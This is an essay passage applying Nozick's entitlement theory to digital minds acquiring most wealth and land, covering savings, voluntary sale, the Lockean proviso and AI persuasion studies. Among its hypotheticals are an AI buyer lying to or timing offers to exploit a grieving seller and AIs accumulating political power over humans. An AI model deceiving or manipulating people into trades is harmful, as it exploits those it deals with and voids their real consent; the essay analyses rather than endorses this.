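Many people have nothing to sell. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent.

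Poorer Americans who have some wealth often hold it in a house, which is a bad asset for an automated economy. A cheap house doesn't help produce robots, computers or energy. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, and little comes from the land itself. The price of a median US house could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners therefore own much less of the scarce factor in Korinek's model than their home values suggest.

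Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources, not counting urban land, receive about 5 percent of world income. They think this share may stay low for a long time before rising to 100 percent as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Humans who sold their natural resources early, at prices that did not anticipate this rise, would miss most of it.

### When the savers are digital minds

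In their essay, Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as capital that people own and leave to their descendants or to charitable trusts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that they consider trusts, but not AIs, as a growing class of owner. He argues that the best returns would go to AIs that had the job of earning them, so AIs with the right to own capital would end up with all of it, even if everyone respected human property.

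Self-owning digital minds could have most of the traits that Trammell and Patel say will decide who owns the future. They need not die, so their wealth need not pass to a careless heir. Trammell and Patel also mention that AI agents may find it much easier than humans to commit to a policy. Digital minds would start out poor, but that would only delay them. If they began with 0.001 percent of wealth instead of 0.1 percent, they would take 154 years longer to reach half with a 3-point gap, and 46 years longer with a 10-point gap.

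It is less obvious that digital minds would be patient, because they might think much faster than people. Consider a mind that runs at 100 times human speed and discounts at 2 percent per year of its own experience. It experiences a century while waiting one calendar year for rent, so it values that rent at about 14 percent of face value, compared with 95 percent for the farmer. Under these assumptions, the digital mind would sell land rather than buy it.

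But the average digital mind may matter less than the most frugal one. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Trammell compares two people who start out equally rich. One eventually has all the machines and output he wants, while the other always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. The second saves more and in the long run holds most of the wealth. Patel adds that a few such owners would be enough, because their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. A single patient digital mind that kept buying could still come to hold most of the wealth, even if ten thousand others spent freely.

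The economist Alex Imas is more doubtful. He says that people rarely want wealth purely for its own sake, and that the great industrialists eventually spent their money on things they wanted and on building libraries. Patel replies that they did so because they were going to die. Imas accepts that very long lives would change much of his account. Past fortunes that were spent or given away are therefore weak evidence about owners who do not age. Imas also says he has no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans.

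Humans could try to keep pace by buying a share of everything. A person with an index fund earns roughly the market return, however clever the other investors are, and would lose ground only by saving less than they do. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay, doubts this would work. He argues that rapid change creates new forms of capital that ordinary investors cannot easily buy, and that AIs would know more about them. Trammell is less worried, because private companies still account for well under 20 percent of the total market value of US firms, excluding the smallest, and the largest AI developers seemed likely to go public. He adds that AI might make it easier for companies to deal with disclosure requirements and other obstacles to going public.

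Even with equal returns, humans differ greatly in how much they can save. If an index fund pays 3 percent and a person needs $30,000 a year to live, someone with $1 million and no wage must spend the entire return. Someone with $100 million needs to spend only 1 percent of the return and could save almost as fast as any digital mind. The humans who kept their share would therefore mostly be those who were already very rich.

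### Limits to accumulation

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks that Trammell and Patel confuse a rising capital share with one that reaches 100 percent. He accepts that capital's share of income could climb from 30 percent to 70 or 80 percent as machines replace workers more easily. But labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, so that humans had no comparative advantage in anything, or if the return on capital stayed high enough to attract more saving, however much capital already existed.

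The second condition is hard to meet. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent for waiting, and must also cover the cost of replacing machines that wear out or become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, an investment in it has to earn about 33 percent to be worth making. If returns fall below that level, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share of income.

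Obsolescence may be slower than this. Patel reports that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although newer chips are much better. As models improve, an hour of computing becomes more valuable, even on old hardware. But a chip shortage could temporarily produce the same pattern, so the example does not refute Albrecht.

Albrecht's argument offers less reassurance about human owners than about human workers. His model limits how much capital exists but does not distinguish between patient and impatient owners. If humans stop saving when the return falls to 5 percent and digital minds keep saving until it reaches 2 percent, the additional capital belongs to digital minds, and impatient humans also sell them some of the existing capital. Capital's share of income could then settle at 70 percent while digital minds owned nearly all of the capital.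 As Albrecht points out, a shortage of land would also stop capital from growing forever, but landowners would collect the rent.

Falling prices might also limit digital minds' share of wealth. Patel observes that the number of transistors has grown about a trillion-fold while computing's share of the economy has fallen, because each transistor has become so cheap. Digital minds might likewise own almost all the robots without owning almost all the wealth, if robots became cheap and people still paid highly for human performers, doctors and teachers. But digital minds with no taste for human company would buy more machines and energy instead, and as they became richer, their tastes would increasingly determine what was expensive.

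### One ten-thousandth of an enormous economy

Shulman and Bostrom make the best-known case for not worrying about the share. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, this split may be at least 90 percent as desirable as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now.

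The 90 percent figure is a judgement, but the optimism rests on simple arithmetic. Humans who owned 0.01 percent of all wealth would be as rich as they are today if total wealth were 10,000 times larger, and 100 times richer if it were a million times larger. Trade could lead to the same split. If digital minds began with 0.1 percent of all wealth and their wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, the human share would fall to 0.01 percent after about 161 years. If human wealth grew by 2 percent a year over that period, humans would end up about 25 times richer.

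Shulman and Bostrom offer the split as a compromise that people might agree on in advance, and such an agreement could specify how much each person receives. Trade doesn't guarantee anyone a particular amount. Suppose total human wealth grows 100-fold and each household keeps its present fraction of it. A household with $10,000 ends up with $1 million, while a household with nothing still has nothing. Those left out would include the quarter of Americans who have no wealth, as well as sellers who had spent the proceeds, and the sellers' children.

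Poor countries would also be at a disadvantage. They have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and making better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to slow or end once machines can replace workers, leaving incomes per person roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Natural resources would not necessarily help, because foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

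Trammell offers one reason for hope in the interview with Patel, which is that an economy productive enough to replace most workers would probably also pay high interest or make most goods much cheaper. At 30 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $190,000 in twenty years. Interest that high would rescue many people with small savings, as long as they could afford to leave the money alone. It would not help people with no savings, and cheaper manufactured goods would not bring down the price of land or energy if digital minds were bidding for them.

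People without capital or an adequate wage would then depend on gifts or public support. Zvi Mowshowitz expects this help to cost very little compared with the wealth available, but says these people would die without it. Entitlement theory permits such gifts but does not require them.

### If everyone is richer, does the share still matter?

Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if others owned galaxies. He also mentions a *Nature* review of many studies, which found that economic inequality does not amount to poor well-being or mental health. That evidence comes from human societies, none of which had a group with 10,000 times the resources of everyone else.

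Status would be a problem mainly for people who compared themselves with digital minds. Few people today feel poor beside a university endowment, and humans might go on comparing themselves with their neighbours. But some goods are scarce whatever people's attitudes. Trammell and Patel imagine that the owners of huge fortunes might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring ordinary houses around Kansas City. Humans could then be very rich by today's standards and still lose the places they cared about.

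Power is a stronger reason to care about the share, as Mowshowitz also accepts, because owners can use great wealth to influence elections, officials and the press. Digital minds might not need to spend money to gain this influence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would give political control to a large digital majority, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. A human who had become 25 times richer would then hold that wealth under rules that the digital majority could change.

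Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some political power after their labour loses its value. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that this ability may remain widespread. Kulveit replies that biological weapons mostly threaten humans and would not worry a state that ran largely on machines, and that a state with reason to fear its people would have an interest in reducing their number.

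Wealthy owners would have fewer favours to buy from Nozick's minimal state, because it hands out no subsidies and protects no industry from competition. But it would still have courts, police and an army, and humans with 0.01 percent of all wealth could pay for only a very small part of them.

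## Is every sale voluntary and every title clean?

However much land digital minds buy, entitlement theory protects their title only if the sellers agreed voluntarily and had good titles to pass on.

Suppose a bookkeeper needs $20 a day to live and owns a small field that brings in $10 a day in rent. She used to earn another $30 a day from her work, but digital bookkeepers now charge so little that clients pay her only $1. A digital mind offers her $80,000 for the field, a fair market price. She would rather keep it, but she can't live on $11 a day, so she sells. Even without interest, the money will cover the gap between her wage and her needs for about eleven and a half years.

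### Nozick's account of voluntary choice

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that whether people with only bad options choose voluntarily depends on what has limited their options. Limits set by nature do not make a choice involuntary. Someone who would rather fly unaided, for example, still walks voluntarily. Limits that come from other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did.

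Nozick gives the example of twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Each sex agrees on how to rank the other, so the women run from A to Z and the men from A′ to Z′, most desirable first. A and A′ marry each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but A and A′ are taken, so B and B′ marry. The options shrink with each wedding until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. In Nozick's view, Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily, because everyone else acted within their rights.

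Nozick then applies the same reasoning to a worker, also called Z, who must take a job or starve. Z works voluntarily if everybody whose choices left him in this position acted voluntarily and within their rights.

The bookkeeper is in much the same position. The digital bookkeepers had a right to work cheaply, and her clients had a right to hire them. Nobody was obliged to offer her a better wage, so on Nozick's account she sells her field voluntarily.

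Under this account, the verdict would be different if somebody along the way had acted wrongfully. Suppose the digital bookkeepers are so cheap because they run on stolen computers. The theft then helped narrow her options, but Nozick does not explain how much a wrong must contribute to make her choice involuntary. In a market with millions of sellers, some will always have broken the rules, so if any violation were enough, hardly any sale would be voluntary. A more workable test would be whether she would still have had to sell without the theft.

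### The objection that she had no choice

G. A. Cohen thought that Nozick had misdescribed what it is to be forced. In one of Cohen's examples, a villager regularly walks across a farmer's land until the farmer puts up a fence that nobody can climb. On Nozick's account, the fence forces the villager to take another route if he had a right of way, but not if he crossed only because the farmer tolerated it, even though the fence and the detour are the same in both cases. Cohen added that this account also implies that a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to stay in prison.

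Cohen also complained that the theory is circular. Libertarians defend market outcomes because people chose them freely, but Nozick judges whether a choice was free by whether anyone violated a right. The bookkeeper's sale therefore counts as voluntary only if digital minds already have the right to copy themselves, keep their wages and buy land. Pointing out that she signed won't persuade someone who doubts that they have those rights.

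A libertarian can concede that circumstances may have forced the bookkeeper to sell and still defend the sale. On this view, justice depends on whether anyone wronged her, and a buyer who offers a needy person a fair price has not. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the usual case for the market. Libertarians could no longer say that the new distribution of land reflects what people freely chose, only that nobody violated anyone's rights.

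The philosopher Serena Olsaretti developed the objection into a rival account of voluntariness. In *The free market, force and choice* (2009), she distinguishes whether a person is free from whether she chooses voluntarily, two questions that Nozick treats as one. Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, and that acceptability is objective. Going without food or shelter is not an acceptable alternative.

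Hirose's review of Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* explains where Olsaretti thinks Nozick goes wrong. Nozick argues that an employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights, and so does not make the worker unfree. He then infers that the worker chooses voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects this last step. In her view, a worker who takes a dangerous, badly paid job only because he would otherwise starve does not choose it voluntarily, even though nobody has curtailed his freedom.

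The word "because" means that a person without acceptable alternatives still acts voluntarily on this account if she would have done the same thing with better options, as Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*. Her beliefs also matter, so if she sells because she wrongly thinks she would otherwise starve, her choice is not voluntary.

| Why the owner sells | Nozick's account | Olsaretti's account |
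|---|---|---|
| She has an adequate income and likes the price | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Lawful competition has destroyed her wage, and she would otherwise go hungry | Voluntary | Not voluntary |
| She would otherwise go hungry, but she had wanted to sell and move to the coast anyway | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| She wrongly believes that she would otherwise go hungry | Voluntary, if nobody deceived her | Not voluntary |
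| A thief has taken her savings, and she would otherwise go hungry | Not voluntary | Not voluntary |

Olsaretti's objection does not apply to the comfortable owner in the first row, who sells because she is less patient than the digital buyer. She has acceptable alternatives, so her sale is voluntary on both accounts. Olsaretti concludes that libertarians should support a guaranteed minimum and some regulation of the market, so that everyone has acceptable options. But a guaranteed minimum would make more sales voluntary, and digital minds could still end up with the land.

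### How libertarians reply to Olsaretti

Bornschein argues that libertarians could accept Olsaretti's account without accepting her conclusion. The state would have to fund the guaranteed minimum by taxing people who had not voluntarily agreed to pay. A libertarian who insists on voluntary consent must object to that tax too. Besides, leaving someone to starve may be appalling, but it is not interference, so it does not breach a rule about when people may interfere with one another.

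According to Bornschein, contract law would change. Courts would have to refuse to enforce any agreement that someone made because they had no acceptable alternative, including agreements between two very poor people. That would hurt the people Olsaretti wants to help. If a court might return the bookkeeper's field to her after a sale, nobody will pay her $80,000 for it, and she will be left with the field and $11 a day.

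This is a strong argument against deriving a welfare state from Olsaretti's account, but it does not show that the bookkeeper sold voluntarily. A libertarian who adopts the account and also thinks that only voluntary transfers pass on a title must conclude that the digital mind does not own the field.

Philosophers also disagree about the buyer's part in the seller's predicament. Gordon Barnes imagines that you are lost in the desert and meet someone who offers to let you follow him out. You have no acceptable alternative, but he has done you no injustice. Olsaretti answers that an exchange might be unjust only if one side intentionally and avoidably contributes to the other's being forced. The guide would contribute in this way if he demanded ten years of work at subsistence wages in return for his help. Bornschein doubts that even this guide would contribute to your being forced, because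 he did not cause you to be lost.

A digital mind that pays the bookkeeper a fair price for her field is like the helpful guide, while one that offers only $5,000 because it knows she has run out of food is like the other guide. Competing buyers would normally outbid that offer. Digital minds as a group helped cause her predicament by undercutting her wages, which makes their position worse than the guide's. But the one that bought her field may never have done any bookkeeping, so it is hard to hold it responsible.

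In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay objects that options are more or less acceptable, whereas an exchange is either just or unjust. This raises the fair question of whether the bookkeeper's sale would be voluntary if she had $19 a day instead of $11. But the law often draws a line on a continuous scale, as it does with the age of majority. A vague boundary also leaves many clear cases, and a choice between selling and going hungry is surely one of them.

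### When does skill become fraud?

Nozick's minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud. Some philosophers doubt that his principles justify the protection against fraud, because a fraud victim, unlike a theft victim, hands over the property willingly. James Child's *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* argues that basic libertarian rights do not support a ban on fraud, and that libertarians who add one have no principled way to exclude bans on harsh prices or unequal bargaining power. *Asymmetric information, libertarianism, and fraud* (Steiner, 2019) agrees that the ban does not follow from libertarian first principles, but argues that those principles permit and even require it under certain conditions.

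Libertarians can also reply that consent has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boxer who agrees to a match and so waives his right not to be hit on the nose, but has not agreed to fight someone with lead in his gloves. Similarly, if a digital mind tells the bookkeeper that the government is about to seize her field, she agrees to sell only on the understanding that this is true. If it is a lie, she has not agreed to the sale that took place, and the digital mind has no title to the field. The reply works best when the contract states the condition, because otherwise people will disagree about which assumptions were part of the deal.

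Withholding information is harder to condemn. Suppose some land yields 0.5 a year, and a digital mind has worked out that the yield will soon rise to 2.5. An owner who expects no change and discounts at 5 percent a year thinks the land is worth 10, when it is worth about 50 to her. If the digital mind offers 12, she will think she has done well. Libertarians usually allow this, since the digital mind made the forecast itself and owes nobody the result. But if she asks whether it expects the yield to rise and it says no, it is lying. Human sellers could protect themselves to some extent by always asking and by writing the answer into the contract.

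Digital minds might also bargain better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's AI model, Claude, asked employees what they wanted to sell and at what price, and AI agents then negotiated for them. Two of the four parallel markets used only Opus, and the other two mixed it with Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. The stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

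Negotiating well violates no principle of entitlement theory. Both sides can still gain from the trade, and under the theory its justice does not depend on how evenly they share the gains. The experiment covered small sales between colleagues who all had AI agents, so it reveals little about a human negotiating alone with a digital mind over a farm. But it suggests that a human seller should hire an agent as good as the buyer's, and that sellers who don't may never find out how much money they lost.

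### Exploiting weaknesses, and the evidence on persuasion

Now suppose the digital mind has studied the bookkeeper's messages and knows that she agrees to almost anything when she is grieving. It makes its offer on the anniversary of her husband's death. Everything it tells her is true, but it has timed the offer for when she is least able to judge it.

On Nozick's account, whether the sale was voluntary depends on whether the digital mind had a right to act as it did, so the account doesn't settle this case. The better argument against the sale is that Nozick gives people rights partly because they can guide their lives by an overall conception of the life they want to lead. A buyer that deliberately works around this ability gets the seller's signature without her considered agreement. But advertisers and charming salespeople also do this to some degree, and a libertarian would not want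 to cancel every sale that involved charm.

Ordinary law does not always protect the seller, even when the buyer lies. *A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticizes American courts for protecting victims of deceit only if it was reasonable for them to rely on the lie. A fraudster can then escape liability by persuading the court that a reasonable person would not have believed him. Under such a rule, a digital mind would face less legal risk from a lie tailored to one gullible person than from a lie good enough to fool everybody.

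*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI has become. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

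The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of a partner's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to suspect it of making things up.

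In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21. This is the closest the study comes to a sale, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from selling a farm. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople or negotiators, face-to-face conversations, or persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted. They note that results may differ when the stakes are higher.

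Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is somewhat reassuring for politics, but a land sale is permanent, so the owner needs to stay persuaded only until she signs. Sellers could reduce the risk by insisting on a waiting period in the contract, which entitlement theory allows.

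The AI also failed to persuade about half of the people who initially opposed the position they were discussing. After the conversation, 48 percent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of opponents who talked to humans. If digital minds could get almost anyone to sign almost anything, a human's consent would no longer be evidence of what that person wanted, and trade between them would start to resemble an adult buying a child's inheritance for sweets. Libertarians already treat a child's consent as invalid, but they have not had to consider buyers who could take advantage of a competent adult just as easily.

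### If the property was stolen in the first place

A thief cannot pass on a title he does not have. If he sells a stolen goat to an honest buyer, the goat still belongs to its original owner, and the buyer has a claim against the thief for the money. Later sales do not make the title valid, so a digital mind could pay a fair price to a willing seller and still not own what it bought.

The earliest wealth of digital minds might not have a clean title. Authors have sued several AI companies for training models on their books without permission. In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

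Suppose such copying was unjust and a digital mind later emerged from the training. The company did the copying before the digital mind could act, so the company owes the debt. Someone who learned accountancy from a stolen textbook still has a right to her wages. The authors whose work was copied might have a claim on whatever the digital mind paid the company for its training, but that debt would be limited, so it would delay accumulation without preventing it. Some libertarians would not recognize even this debt, because they reject intellectual property altogether.

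Land raises a larger problem, because many present titles go back to conquest or expropriation. South Africa's Restitution of Land Rights Act of 1994 allows people and their descendants to claim land lost through racially discriminatory laws or practices after 19 June 1913. If a farm's title rests on such a loss, selling the farm to a digital mind does not remove the claim. Some humans could therefore recover land from digital minds, but they would have had the same claim against the human seller if she had kept the farm.

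This weakens the claims of human owners in general, because entitlement theory protects land less firmly when its owner cannot trace it to a just beginning. Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that, without a full account of rectification for a particular society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments there unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify it. Digital minds that wanted human land could quote this passage against its owners, and humans could quote it in support of taxing digital landowners.

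Digital minds might also have claims as victims. If they had moral status while humans owned them, their owners may have been taking the product of forced labour. In the earlier example, the first digital minds earned 4 per unit more than they needed, so an owner who kept that surplus for ten periods would have taken 40. The owner might deduct the cost of building and training them, but the rest would resemble back wages owed to a slave. Rectification could then require humans to hand over a large part of their wealth before digital minds had bought anything.

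Nozick suggests that where the historical record is poor, a patterned principle might serve as a rule of thumb for repairing injustice. His example, which he admits may be implausible, is to arrange society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. He assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they otherwise would have been, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to include victims of the most serious injustices, or their descendants.

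Those assumptions fit some societies today better than they would an economy with digital minds. A human whose wages had collapsed through lawful competition would be poor without having been wronged. The worst-off group might not be human, since most digital minds could be copies that earned just enough to keep running. Some might once have been property. A rule meant to help the victims of past wrongs could then transfer resources from human landowners to poor digital minds.

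Nozick adds that past injustices might be so great that a more extensive state is necessary in the short run. Once that state had corrected them, holdings would be just and people could trade them as before, so digital minds could again buy most property.

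## Does the Lockean proviso limit what digital minds may accumulate?

Suppose digital minds have bought all the habitable land on earth from willing sellers with good titles. A woman who owns nothing would then need an owner's permission to sleep, grow food or collect solar energy anywhere. Each sale was just, but the Lockean proviso still requires that ownership not leave her worse off by ending her freedom to use the land, and Nozick extends this condition to later purchases. How much the proviso helps her depends on what situation we compare hers with, which Nozick never settled.

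### What counts as making others worse off?

The proviso is named after the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers an argument that this condition would rule out all permanent property. Suppose Z is the first person to find no land left to claim. Y, who took the last plot, left Z worse off, so Y's claim fails. But then X, who claimed the plot before that, left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X's claim fails too. By the same reasoning, every earlier claim fails, including A's claim to the first plot.

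Nozick answers that Z could lose the chance to become an owner, or the chance to use land without owning it, for example to graze a goat. A stringent proviso would forbid both losses unless something made up for them, while the weaker one that Nozick adopts forbids only the loss of use. If some common land remains for Z's goat, Y's claim can stand, so the argument does not reach back to A.

Nozick's weaker proviso doesn't count the loss of opportunities to appropriate. If digital minds had acquired every field, humans born later could not complain merely that there was nothing left to claim. Nozick also excludes losses from competition. If I gather materials, make the same goods as you and take your customers, I have worsened your position, but the proviso doesn't cover that loss. So a bookkeeper undercut by digital rivals can't complain under the proviso about her lost wages. She could complain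 only that she can no longer use land or some other natural resource.

Even then, an owner can satisfy the proviso by compensating people so that they are no worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that owners who violate the proviso must pay compensation but can keep their holdings. Nozick's own wording is a little harsher. He calls an appropriation illegitimate if the owner does not compensate, and finds it hard to keep calling the holding "his property" without reservation.

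### Water holes, islands and medicines

Nozick writes that nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to someone who owns one water hole among many if all the others dry up, even though the drought is not his fault. Nor may the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked castaway to leave. Nozick thinks the owner never had a right to exclude the castaway, because his title was subject to the proviso from the start, so the castaway's need does not override any right of the owner's.

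The Lockean proviso continues to limit a holding through every sale, an effect Nozick calls its "historical shadow." If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may appropriate some of it and buy the rest. The combination would violate the proviso even if the original appropriation was harmless and every purchase was fair. The same limit would apply to a digital mind that bought a farm, however many previous owners the farm had.

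Schwember and Loewe (2021), in *No empeorar la situación de otros* ("Not worsening the situation of others"), emphasize that the proviso entitles outsiders to use a thing, not to own it. They argue that all the land in the world could be private, as long as people could still use it when they needed to and had no alternative, provided such use had been possible before. The castaway may stay on the beach but may not rent parts of it to tourists. They also quote Nozick's worry that someone could trap a person by buying all the land around her, a problem he refers to the proviso. A human whose house was surrounded by farmland owned by digital minds would presumably have a right to walk out across it, but not to own the path.

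The proviso gives no such access to things that would not exist without their owner. Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a life-saving drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He controls the total supply of the drug, but he has deprived nobody, because the chemicals are still easy to get. Digital minds could likewise refuse to share most of what they invented or manufactured. A human excluded from land or sunlight has a better case, because both would exist without the digital mind.

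Some natural resources would be harder to classify. Nozick says in a footnote that the desert case would be different if the remaining water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. Digital minds that protected a coast from the rising sea might therefore have a stronger title to it than to the farmland behind it. Nozick also discusses someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. This deprives nobody at first, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, others become more likely to have found it, so Nozick suggests limiting the finder's rights, perhaps by restricting his power to bequeath the substance. Digital minds that collected energy far from Earth would be in a similar position, except that a limit on bequests would not affect an owner that never died.

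### Would rising prices stop the buyers?

Nozick believed that a free market would not violate the proviso, partly because the more of a scarce thing somebody buys, the more the remaining owners will charge, which makes it increasingly hard to buy it all. He allowed for unusual exceptions. For example, a buyer might secretly bid to every owner at the same time, and each might sell because he believes he can easily buy more from the others.

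This is a good reason to doubt that one rich human will corner the world's water, but it is less reassuring about digital minds. In the earlier example, a patient digital buyer would pay up to 125 for land that was worth only 50 to its human owner, so most humans would have sold long before the buyer lost interest. The buyer could also use the rent from each purchase to pay for the next one. No single digital mind would have to buy everything, since a million of them could buy one farm each.

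Some humans would refuse to sell their land at any price, so humans might still own some land for a long time. Those who did sell would benefit from the rising price. But neither would help people who never had any land, and they are the most likely to need the proviso's protection.

Nozick's other reason is that private property makes an economy much more productive. It gives control of resources to people who can use them well, encourages experiments, and gives owners a reason to save for the future. He concludes that, except in a catastrophe, hardly anyone in such an economy could be worse off than they would be if nothing were privately owned.

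He also suggests gauging how much depends on this comparison by estimating what percentage of income comes from untransformed natural resources, mainly land rent and the price of raw materials in the ground. Trammell and Patel's estimate, which leaves out urban land, was about 5 percent, but rent is half of all output in the worked example from Korinek's model. The choice of baseline would therefore matter far more in an economy of digital minds than it did when Nozick wrote.

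### What people would get from common land

This calculation, which is not from Nozick or Korinek, applies the earlier production formula to unowned land. As before, there is one unit of humans, a unit of digital minds does ten times the work of a unit of humans, and each unit costs 1 to sustain. Once copying stops, a landless human in the private economy earns 0.1.

On common land there is no rent, so the workers share the entire output in proportion to their work. Output is the square root of effective labour, E, so one unit of humans receives √E / E, or 1/√E. If only humans use the land, E is 1 and they receive 1, which is exactly what they need. The landless human's 0.1 falls short of this by 0.9, so the landowners violate the proviso unless they make up the difference.

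If digital minds may use the common land too, each unit of them receives 10/√E. Copying is profitable until this falls to 1, at E = 100. The humans then receive 1/√100, or 0.1, which equals the landless wage. Private ownership has therefore left nobody worse off and satisfies the proviso, although humans have only a tenth of what they need to live.

| Who owns and uses the land | Effective labour | Income of one unit of landless humans |
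|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns it; only humans use it | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody owns it; humans and digital minds use it | 100 | 0.1 |
| Private owners, who spend none of the rent on running extra copies | 25 | 0.1 |
| Digital minds, who spend all the rent on running extra copies | about 100 | 0.05 |

In the last row, digital landowners violate the proviso even if the baseline includes digital minds. Humans face about as much competition as they would on common land, but half of what they produce goes to the landowners as rent. The landowners would have to pay them another 0.05 to satisfy the proviso.

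The calculation assumes that common land is as productive as private land, which Nozick would deny. If it were only half as productive, humans on their own would get 0.5, still well above 0.1. Private ownership would leave landless humans no worse off only if common land were at most a tenth as productive. With digital minds present, the productivity of the common land makes no difference to humans as long as copying is still profitable. On poorer land, copying stops sooner, but humans still end up with 0.1.

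Common land might well be less than a tenth as productive as modern private land, since foraging could not feed today's population. But a world that had never had private property would presumably have had far fewer people, who on average would have found enough to live on. Nozick does not say which comparison he means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both how well off someone would have been if everything natural had stayed common and how well off she would be if it all became common now. The landless woman does much better under the first comparison.

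### Do digital minds belong in the baseline?

A world without property would probably not have chip factories, data centres or AI companies. If the baseline is what would really have happened without appropriation, it contains no digital minds, at least for a very long time. Even if they had existed, they could hardly have kept their hardware running when anyone was free to take it. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, a paper that defends the low baseline as the correct reading of Nozick, similarly describes a world without ownership that still makes progress, but extremely slowly.

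The argument for including digital minds in the baseline is that the proviso is supposed to compensate people for what ownership takes from them, not for the existence of others. Someone who finds the common pasture crowded because her neighbours have had many children has no complaint under the proviso. If digital minds have moral status, they are free to use unowned land too, and humans never had a right to keep them off it. Including them isolates the effect of ownership. Otherwise, landowners would have to compensate humans for competition from digital workers, which is one of the harms that Nozick expressly excludes.

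The argument for including digital minds fits Nozick's exclusions better, but leaving them out better fits his way of asking what would have happened otherwise. His discussion of patents suggests a compromise. He lets inventors exclude others from an invention, but only for roughly as long as someone else would have taken to invent it. Similarly, landowners might have to compensate humans by the humans-only standard until a world without property would have produced digital minds, and by the shared standard after that. Nobody could calculate that date, but Nozick also offers his patent limit only as a rule of thumb.

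Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, would compare the landless woman's position with a world in which the particular owner had never existed. He objects to judging an appropriation by the benefits of the whole property system. Suppose a nurse hides a small metal sphere in a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than without the operation, but that does not justify hiding the sphere. The right comparison is with the same operation performed without this nurse.

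Spafford's baseline removes only one digital landowner at a time, so it favours humans less than it seems to. If a single digital mind had never existed, another copy would soon have taken its place on the common land, and humans would still receive about 0.1. Their income would return to 1 only if none of the digital minds had existed.

### Whom does the proviso protect?

The test applies to each person separately. If digital minds made a million human shareholders rich and left one woman below her baseline, the shareholders' gains would not cancel her loss. But her own gains from living with private property would count. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* illustrates this with Teima, who lives on the low Pacific islands of Kiribati, which the rising sea threatens to cover. She has already benefited from private property, so others might satisfy the proviso just by moving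 her to a country such as Australia, perhaps with a little money. By the same reasoning, landowners might owe the bookkeeper, who earned a good wage for years, less than they would owe a landless child born after wages had collapsed.

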